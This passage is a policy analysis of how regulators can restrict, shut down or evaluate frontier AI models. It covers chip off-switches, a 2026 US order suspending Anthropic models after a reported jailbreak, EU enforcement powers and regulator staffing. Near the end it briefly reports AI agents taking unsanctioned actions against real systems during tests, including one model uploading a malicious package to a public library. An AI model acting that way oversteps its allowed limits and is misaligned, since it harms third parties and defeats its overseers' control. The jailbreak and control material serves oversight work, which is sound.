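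The government sent its order to Anthropic and didn't publicly ask Amazon to cut off the model. A cutoff by Amazon alone might not have worked, since Anthropic also sells its models directly and through Google and Microsoft. Amazon was much more useful as a source of evidence than it would have been as the only enforcer.

### Controls built into chips

If cloud operators have too strong a conflict of interest, or customers can avoid them too easily, a government could put the control in the chip itself, so that it would still apply in private data centres and abroad. Ansari's hardware paper rates 20 controls over computing by how close they are to being ready for use.

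| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, closing accounts, export controls, rough power monitoring, inspections of data centres |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Locating chips by software, a register of advanced chips, stricter identity checks |
| Needs research | Counting calculations inside the chip, proving how a model was trained, off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only when several parties approve them cryptographically |

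None of the deployable examples requires a new kind of chip, but they depend on cloud operators, customs officers and inspectors, the kinds of helper regulators hoped to rely on less.

Locating a chip is the most practical of the newer ideas. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, at about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the answer takes 10 milliseconds to come back, the chip can be at most

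300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

from the server. Several servers together narrow the area. One estimate that Ansari cites puts the cost below $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers. The method can show that a chip has left the region where its owner said it was, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

An off-switch would go further by disabling a chip that lacks a current licence. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. A licence signed by an authority tops up the allowance, and if it runs out, the circuits stop essential parts of the chip. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for protection against attackers who tamper with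 the chip's power supply or measure its emissions.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues are more optimistic in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). They propose expiring licences and built-in limits on computing as part of a worldwide "pause button" for training, and argue that credible mechanisms already exist. They also concede that not all the mechanisms that require hardware changes are ready. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started in early 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and early 2035, and the older chips would still be running without any switch.

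Nvidia opposes off-switches, and in August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips did not have them and should not. He argued that hackers who found a way into a hidden control could disable the hospitals, banks and other services that depend on the chips. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government plan for phone encryption with built-in official access, in which researchers found serious flaws. The security objection is real, and Ansari lists similar ways to attack such circuits. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers would be reluctant to buy hardware that Washington could turn off. Days before Reber's statement, Chinese officials had summoned the company over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip.

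Nvidia has moved further on tracking, which an industry group it belongs to had called untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its software, which can show the US government where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, also cleared for the defence bill, would require location tracking or another way of monitoring stock for advanced chips sent abroad. Both measures report where a chip is but cannot turn it off.

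Moving the control into hardware shifts the regulator's dependence to the chip maker, which would have to design the control honestly, protect the licence keys and release updates when someone breaks it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be wary of this. It relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. That same month President Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive 11 days earlier. Officials may hesitate to discipline a company if their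 president has just intervened on behalf of its head.

Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own data centres, and Anthropic uses both, so a control on Nvidia's chips alone would miss much of Anthropic's computing. All these companies are American, so a regulator outside the US would face the risk that the US government could forbid them to renew a licence or insist that they do. Some designs would require a majority of several governments to approve a shutdown. That would protect importing countries from one government's decision, but it would also slow an urgent shutdown, and nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

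### App stores and network providers

Many people use chatbots through apps, so Apple and Google can restrict access to a chatbot without owning the computers it runs on. European data protection authorities tried this against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular worldwide in January 2025.

The Italian authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 29 January the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, and the next day the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. People who had already installed the app could reportedly still use it, and DeepSeek's website remained available.

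Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or stop unlawfully sending users' data to China. When it didn't comply, she reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The companies had to review the notice promptly but could decide for themselves whether to remove the app, and neither is known to have done so in response. Kamp chose a type of notice that any member of the public can submit, which left her dependent on the judgement of two American companies. A binding order would have been stronger, though open to challenge in court.

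Removing the app also left the model available. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, and Microsoft began offering it on its own cloud the same day the app disappeared in Italy. This was not a failure for a data protection authority, because people who used Microsoft's copy weren't sending their data to DeepSeek, but the removal would have achieved very little for a regulator worried about what the model itself could do.

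Under the AI Act, authorities can also reach third parties through the EU's general rules on unsafe products. If an AI system poses a serious risk and nothing else would remove it, the authority can first require the removal of content or a warning to users on the website or app that offers the system. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can require online service providers to restrict access, and can ask other third parties to help. This takes time, because the authority has to show that all these conditions are met.

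The route applies to AI systems such as chatbots. For general-purpose models, the Act allows the Commission to order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, but provides no equivalent step for app stores, cloud operators or network providers. If an uncooperative developer has no European office, the AI Office could therefore issue a valid order that nobody in Europe is obliged to carry out. Extending the product rules to models would close this gap with little effort, at least for models that people reach through a service.

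Network providers can block a website's address, but users can get round this with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Blocking can also cut off unrelated services, because many services on a large cloud share addresses. In October 2024 Italy's system for blocking pirated football broadcasts cut off part of Google Drive. Blocking an AI model served from Amazon's or Google's cloud could cause the same problem. A regulator would do better to ask the cloud operator to close one customer's account, if the operator is within its jurisdiction and willing to act.

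## Making an order to stop a model take effect

Blocking an app or website makes a model harder to reach, but the model keeps running until someone switches it off. For most leading models, the developer's own technical staff have to do that. In June 2026, Anthropic closed its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to all users worldwide within five hours of receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. It reopened them less than three weeks later.

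### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. The government knew the release was coming. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (Irish Times, 2026), which carries a Financial Times report, quotes people close to the matter who say that Commerce Department agencies had tested and approved Fable days earlier. A source close to Anthropic told Axios only that the company had notified the government several times and that nobody objected.

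On Thursday Amazon told officials about the jailbreak its researchers had found in Fable. The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday.

An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Fortune (2026). People close to Anthropic say a 1 p.m. call gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. They deny that it refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was available. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official claims the company said he was at a wellness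 retreat, and a source close to Anthropic denies that there was one.

Both accounts may be largely true. Anthropic's side denies refusing to fix the fault, which is different from denying that it refused to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) relays a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. Nobody could have repaired the safeguards in 90 minutes, so withdrawing the model was the only real way to meet the deadline. A written request with the evidence attached would have made clear what the government asked for and how the company answered. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had received only verbal evidence by that evening.

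The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The requirement would last until the department revised or withdrew it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

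The letter restricted only foreigners' access, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so the company closed both models to everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

A narrower order might have worked almost as well. Fable already passed some requests about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. The government could have required Anthropic to send every request about software flaws to that model until it had a fix ready. Anthropic could probably have done this faster than it could check millions of passports, and most users would have kept the service.

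Several parties had to act before the order could work and before the government could lift it.

| Step | Who acted | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the weakness and report it | Amazon | Amazon could have told only Anthropic |
| Request a fix or withdrawal | White House and Commerce officials | Anthropic could decline |
| Order the restriction | The commerce secretary | A court could have found that he lacked the power |
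| Switch off the models | Anthropic's technical staff | Managers or staff could have refused |
| Repair the safeguards | Anthropic's safety researchers | The order barred the foreign ones from using the models |
| Test the repair | CAISI, the department's own evaluator | Anthropic could have limited its access |
| Lift the restriction | The commerce secretary | The two sides could have disagreed on what counted as repaired |

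#### The ban on foreign staff

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in the United States. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government from the work.

Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, two weeks after the order. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the exemption covered Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the model with the weak safeguard. It is unclear how much this slowed the repair. A regulator could avoid the problem by exempting a named list of repair staff from the start. If it feared that one of them might pass secrets abroad, it could require them to work on company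 premises and have their work logged.

#### Doubts about the legal power

The letter relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers considered it unprecedented to use these powers to bar every foreigner in the world. The department had also told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

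No court decided the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order but dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The next developer to receive such a letter could therefore raise the same objection, and a developer with less to lose might refuse to comply until a judge ruled.

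The decision also had few internal checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other departments had reviewed the letter and that the law required no review. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the bureau had evaluated the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

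#### The repair and the conditions for lifting the order

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. According to press accounts they cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer can provide this, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way.

Anthropic eventually made a more modest repair by training an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests for programming help more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this describes CAISI's view fairly, the government shut down a model whose original safeguards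 its own testers rated highly. Testing the jailbreak first would have shown this before hundreds of millions of people lost access.

On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it withdrew the remaining restrictions. According to Reuters, as relayed by DW, Lutnick's final letter listed Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

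Anthropic's list of commitments is more specific. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with company staff to help them, and a share of its computing power for government research. These commitments would be useful to a regulator, but no statute requires them. They depend on a secretary's threat to act again, which a later secretary may not want to make.

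The order also influenced companies that never received it. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Kessler told the committee that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal". But Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, warned about "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*).

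### The EU's powers to restrict or withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. A request to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a large-scale danger. A request to withdraw a model need only be "necessary and appropriate".

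The Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply with a request. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The result would resemble the deal that ended the American ban, but with a formal legal decision behind it. If the developer breaks those commitments, the Commission can reopen the case.

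The European Commission's procedural rules of July 2026 allow interim measures in emergencies. Under Article 5(3), the Commission can keep a model off the market when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only a "prima facie" finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and doesn't have to complete an investigation or wait for a dialogue.

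The need to show a breach could be a serious obstacle, because a developer may have assessed a model's risks properly and still missed a weakness that a jailbreak reveals. To act on the Amazon report in June, the Commission would have had to argue that Anthropic had failed in its duty to reduce serious risks. That would have been hard if, as Anthropic says, several older models could do the same thing.

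A developer could also argue that the Commission had no authority to create a power to ban models in these rules, which rest on two articles of the AI Act, one about evaluations and one about fines. The power applies "before opening proceedings", so it's unclear whether the Commission can still use it once a formal case is under way. The Act lets the Commission fine a developer for ignoring an Article 93 request, but its list of conduct that can be fined doesn't mention interim measures. A cautious Commission would therefore send an Article 93 request alongside any interim measure. It should also set an end date for the measure, since the rules don't require one.

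When a developer wants to stay in the market, a European order can work as fast as the American one. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day, though some Italians got round the block with virtual private networks. It restored the service on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used data and adding an age check. Blocking a country is much easier than checking nationality, because the developer can go by the user's internet address and billing details.

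### What happens if the developer refuses

Anthropic and OpenAI both complied. A refusal would be harder to deal with in Europe than in the United States, where people as well as companies face criminal penalties and most leading developers have their offices, staff and money. The EU can only fine the developer, and it can't impose daily penalties in cases about models. National courts in the EU must enforce a Commission decision that orders a company to pay money, but the EU treaties don't make other Commission decisions enforceable in the same way, so bailiffs can't shut down a model.

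The developer could also ask the EU's Court of Justice to suspend the order. Filing a case doesn't suspend it, so the developer remains in breach unless a judge does so. A developer that expects to win might accept that risk.

The regulator would then have to work through others. The table ranks the main routes by how soon they could have a noticeable effect and how many users they would reach. The times are rough estimates and assume the regulator already has the necessary legal power.

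| Route | Likely speed | Reach | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator closes the account | Hours to days | All users of the copies on its machines, in every country | Developers with their own data centres or another operator |
| Court order against the developer | Days in an emergency, months if contested | The company and any managers within the court's territory | Companies with nothing and nobody in that territory |
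| Network block | Days | Most casual users in one country | Anyone with a virtual private network |
| Ban on selling or using the model | Weeks | Businesses in one market that obey the law | Private users and careless businesses |
| Payment block | Weeks | Paying customers, possibly in many countries | Users of free services, customers who find another way to pay |

In the United States, a court injunction against a company also binds its officers and employees, and others who knowingly help it disobey. A judge can fine or jail those who ignore it. This makes a court order the best support for the other routes, because a cloud operator under an injunction has less reason to worry that its customer will sue. But the AI Act doesn't give the Commission a right to ask a national court to shut down a model, so the Commission would need a national authority with its own grounds to bring the case.

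Cutting off payments does more damage to a developer than to its model. In December 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks said this cost it 95% of its revenue, but its website stayed online. A company with high computing costs might give in sooner, though a state-backed developer might not care.

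None of these routes can recall an open-weight model. If 50,000 people have downloaded one and 99.9% of them delete it when the regulator asks, 50 copies remain, and anyone who has one can upload it again. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone published them on a file-sharing network about a week later. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies kept circulating.

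Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export restrictions because nobody can practically contain them after publication. A regulator can ask hosting sites to remove the files and cloud operators to stop serving the model, which would reduce casual use but wouldn't stop a determined person with enough chips. A stop order therefore has to come before the developer publishes the weights. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to prevent a model from reaching the market, so it could act in time if it learned of the planned release and already had evidence of a breach.

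### Whether a state can compel skilled work

A government can usually find someone to switch off a service, because doing so takes little skill. Repairing a model's safeguards or removing one dangerous ability requires people who know the model well, and it may be difficult to force them if they refuse.

#### Apple and the FBI

The best-known test of this came after two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone that one of them had used, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove this protection and let the FBI try passcodes quickly by computer. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions.

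Apple refused. It argued that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company create a product it considered dangerous, and that computer code is a form of speech, which the government can't compel. It estimated that the work would take six to ten engineers and other staff two to four weeks. The New York Times reported that some Apple engineers were prepared to resign rather than do it.

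No higher court settled the matter. The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it another way into the phone. It then opened the phone and dropped the case. Another judge, in New York, had already refused the government a similar order in a drugs case.

The FBI got into the phone because it had another way in, and it could have found that way earlier. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2018 that a specialist FBI unit began asking its contractors for help only shortly before the government went to court, and that one of them was already about 90% of the way to a solution. A regulator that wants a safeguard changed should find out who else could change it before threatening to compel the developer. Outside help will usually be harder to get for an AI model than for a phone, because an outsider needs the weights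 to change the model itself.

Courts may find it easier to forbid a dangerous service than to order someone to improve it. The June order kept Anthropic's models off the market until the company had trained a new classifier. The government didn't order the training, but the company had its own interest in doing it. This method is weaker against a developer that would rather leave the market, and useless once someone has stolen the weights. It also relies on the public being able to do without the model. If hospitals or power companies came to depend on one, a long shutdown could be more dangerous than the fault that prompted it.

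Even if an order to do skilled work is valid, it would bind the company more easily than its staff. The US constitution bans involuntary servitude and the European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour, both with narrow exceptions, so engineers can generally resign. Hundreds of OpenAI's staff threatened to do so in 2023. Those who stay can work slowly or badly, and a regulator without equally skilled people might not notice.

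#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department tried to make Anthropic change its terms for supplying its models. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February, according to press reports, the department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to prioritise national defence orders.

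The law probably could not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic could have argued that a model without its usual restrictions was a different product. The government would also have had to show that Anthropic was essential to national defence while threatening to label it a danger to national security. Amodei pointed out this contradiction at the time.

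In March the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which barred military contractors from using its models in their work for the Pentagon. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop using the models. But in June, officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using the most advanced ones. If a government can't quickly get its own departments to stop using a model, a ban on private customers is likely to be slow to take effect too.

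Anthropic sued, and in August federal judge Rita Lin struck down the designation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she ruled the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, writing that national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after designating it, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

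After the ruling, a Pentagon undersecretary, Emil Michael, insisted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He may have been referring to a separate designation under another statute, which Anthropic is challenging in a different court. Either way, Anthropic's military customers still had reason to hesitate after it won in court.

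The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic was about a contract rather than safety rules, but it made the June export order harder to judge. The administration says the two were unrelated, although the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly linked the order to his earlier decision to expel Anthropic from his department. A government in a dispute with a supplier will struggle to convince others that it is acting only as a regulator. Giving the power to stop models only to departments that don't buy them would help.

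### Who should hold the power to stop a model

Anthropic's chief executive called for a power of this kind two days before he became subject to one. In an essay on 10 June, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The framework that Anthropic published with the essay would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies above certain levels of revenue or research spending (Quartz, 2026).

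Proposals in Congress differ mainly on who could order a model stopped. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying (WLRN, 2026, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

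Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, partly because the organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a Punchbowl report that Anthropic also objected to giving the Commerce Department an "ongoing injunction power", and that disagreements with the company had put an agreement among the three senators on hold. Anthropic's wish for a higher hurdle is understandable, both because it is a developer and because of what it had just been through in June.

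Amodei's plan of 30 November again proposed independent tests, with government authority to block models found unsafe. It also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Others suspect Anthropic of seeking rules that would burden its rivals, an accusation Sacks had already made in October 2025. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company.

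The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October bill use nearly the same test and differ mainly in who applies it and when. In June, a judge would have made the government produce its evidence. The Commerce Department would have had to argue that a technique was about to cause a catastrophe, though by Anthropic's account it gave no more help than older models did. The department would probably have lost, which would have been good if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak but very bad if Sacks was right.

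Asking a judge before stopping a model is risky because some mistakes can't be undone. If a service is wrongly closed, the developer and its users lose days or weeks, but dangerous weights can be published in minutes, and the effects of wrongly allowing that may be permanent. A regulator also has the least evidence at the start, when the developer still holds most of it.

American aviation law lets the regulator act first and requires a quick review. When the FAA decides there is a safety emergency, it can suspend an airline's or pilot's certificate immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency was justified. The board must rule on that question within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. Under the same timetable, Anthropic could have had a ruling on the emergency by 19 June at the latest,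 and Lutnick would have had to put his evidence in writing within a week. Without access to the model and people able to repeat the tests, the reviewers would have to choose between two sets of claims they couldn't check.

Even with a fair procedure, an order to stop a model works only if the developer has the means to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which WLRN describes as a bipartisan House bill, would require developers of advanced AI to maintain ways of suspending their systems or shutting them down. When the June order came, Anthropic could already limit a model to approved customers or pass certain requests to an older one, but it could not check the nationality of the general public at short notice. Because the order was based on nationality, it closed both models to everyone. Requiring developers to tell the regulator which controls they have, by country, type of customer and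 type of request, would help it write orders that stop the dangerous use without stopping the rest.

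## Building the regulator's own means and rehearsing refusal

Regulators write better orders when they employ people who test models themselves. A regulator with its own engineers and computers can run tests, notice inconsistencies in documents and repeat part of an auditor's work. It still needs the developer for some tasks, because only the developer holds the original records, and usually only the developer or its cloud operator can switch a model off.

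### Staff, pay and money

The EU's AI Office had about 145 employees in August 2026, but only about a quarter of them supervised the most powerful models. In June, Commissioner Virkkunen put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Later counts are slightly lower, with 37 in tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays Politico, and about 35 in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, which gives an estimate from the AI researcher Théophile Touzet. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began, but that number is so close to the size of the existing unit that it may refer to the same people.

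Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter, that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Touzet thinks the work needs more than 150. Voss (2024), in *Getting serious about AI rules*, asked for more than 200 people to implement the whole Act when the Office had about 30 doing so. Pour Demain and Voss, a member of the European Parliament, both want stronger enforcement, but even the lowest of these figures is about four times the size of the present unit.

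To grow from 40 people to 160 in four years, the Office needs a net gain of 30 a year. If 15% of its staff also leave each year, it has to recruit about 45 people a year. Its two recruitment rounds for technology specialists in 2024 produced 27 recruits.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published in 2025, found that the Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, taxed at very low rates. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The Office hires only EU citizens, and some candidates accept other jobs during its months-long hiring process. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

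Britain's AI Security Institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can pay more than the usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025.

The American evaluator, CAISI, has much less. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put its operating budget at $15 million in July 2026, while other reports put it at $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to do the tasks the White House has given it.

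A levy on developers could pay for more staff without annual budget fights. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms already pay for their own supervision, up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A levy on AI developers should be based on turnover, because a developer that makes a loss has no net income. At 0.05%, three developers with a turnover of €20 billion each would pay a total of €30 million a year. That would cover 160 staff at $180,000 each including overheads, which comes to $28.8 million, or about €24 million.

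Besides engineers, the Office needs people who can plan an inspection, question a witness and write a decision that courts will uphold. The Commission's competition department has such people, and borrowing a few for a case would be much faster than training new ones. The 60 independent experts on the Office's scientific panel can help design tests, but a panel member with a university job can't set aside all other work for a three-week evaluation.

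Skilled staff are also useful when a developer hands over everything. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that a safety claim rests on decisions about what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. Developers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of such decisions for developers to fill in. Staff who have run similar tests are far more likely to notice that a developer stopped one early.

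### Places to run a model

The Commission has announced three testing facilities, and only one of them is clearly for enforcement.

| Facility | Due | Purpose | Use in an enforcement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | 2027 | Independent evaluations that help developers meet the code of practice | Developers must pass its reports to the AI Office |
| Testing platform run by ENISA and the Commission's research centre | End of 2026 | Trying out AI for cyber defence | Indirect at most, because it isn't for checking compliance |
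| The Commission's own secure test environments | No date given in September | Letting the Commission test the most advanced models itself | Direct |

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the evaluation capacity and the platform in detail. Users of the platform will bring their own access keys for the models, so a developer can end a test by cancelling the key. The Commission's own environments are the least defined of the three. In September the German trade publication etailment, relaying Heise, reported that the Commission was working on them in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not discuss details.

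A secure site has to prevent theft and stop the model from acting outside it. Schwab and colleagues note that in July the British institute recorded 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a misconfigured test, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. A regulator that tests hacking abilities therefore risks causing the kind of incident it is supposed to investigate unless it has simulated targets, a test environment with no open route to the internet and someone watching who can stop the run.

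The number of chips is a smaller problem. A model with two trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model fills 25 chips, and 64 chips can hold two copies with some room for the calculations. Japan's public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 chips of a newer type, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026).

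### What one evaluation might cost

The example below compares an evaluation that the regulator runs itself with the same evaluation run by a contractor. The salaries are based on Transformer's figures, and the other numbers are assumptions.

- Six people work on each evaluation for three months, so one team can do four a year.
- The regulator pays each of them $120,000 a year, the top of the AI Office's range. The contractor pays $500,000, half of what a top AI company might offer. Overheads add 50% to both.
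- The evaluation uses 64 chips for 28 days at $4 an hour per chip, which comes to $172,000.
- The regulator's secure site costs $4 million a year. The contractor has a similar site, spreads the cost over many clients and charges $200,000 for each evaluation.
- One of the regulator's officials supervises the contractor throughout.

| Cost of one evaluation | In-house, four a year | In-house, two a year | Contractor |
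|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | $270,000 | $540,000 | $1,125,000 |
| Supervising official | – | – | $45,000 |
| Computing | $172,000 | $172,000 | $172,000 |
| Secure site | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,442,000** | **$2,712,000** | **$1,542,000** |

Testing in-house is slightly cheaper than using the contractor if the team is always busy, but much more expensive if it isn't. If the secure site cost $8 million a year, the contractor would be cheaper even at four evaluations a year. The saving also depends on the regulator's low pay, which makes recruitment hard. If the regulator matched the contractor's salaries, each in-house evaluation would cost about $2.3 million.

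Cost is therefore a weak argument for doing the work in-house. A better one is that a contractor can withdraw in the middle of a case and take its knowledge with it. Four in-house evaluations a year would cost about $5.8 million, roughly a tenth of the AI Office's €46.5 million but more than a third of CAISI's budget. A sensible compromise is to keep one permanent team and a secure site, and bring in contractors for busy periods. If the contractors work on the regulator's site and leave their tests and notes there, another team can take over.

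### The dependence that remains

Regulators often recruit from the companies they regulate. The AI Office hired Simon Möller from Google, and the British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind. Regulators want such people because they know how developers work. But an engineer who owns shares in a former employer, or hopes for a job with a developer, has a reason to be lenient with that company.

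New recruits usually have to sell their shares and stay off their former employer's cases for a year or two. This can leave a small unit short of staff. If only three people can run a certain hacking test and two of them recently came from the company under investigation, only one can work on the case.

EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and conflicts with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. American law has a firmer rule for senior bank examiners, who can't accept pay from a bank they examined until a year after they leave.

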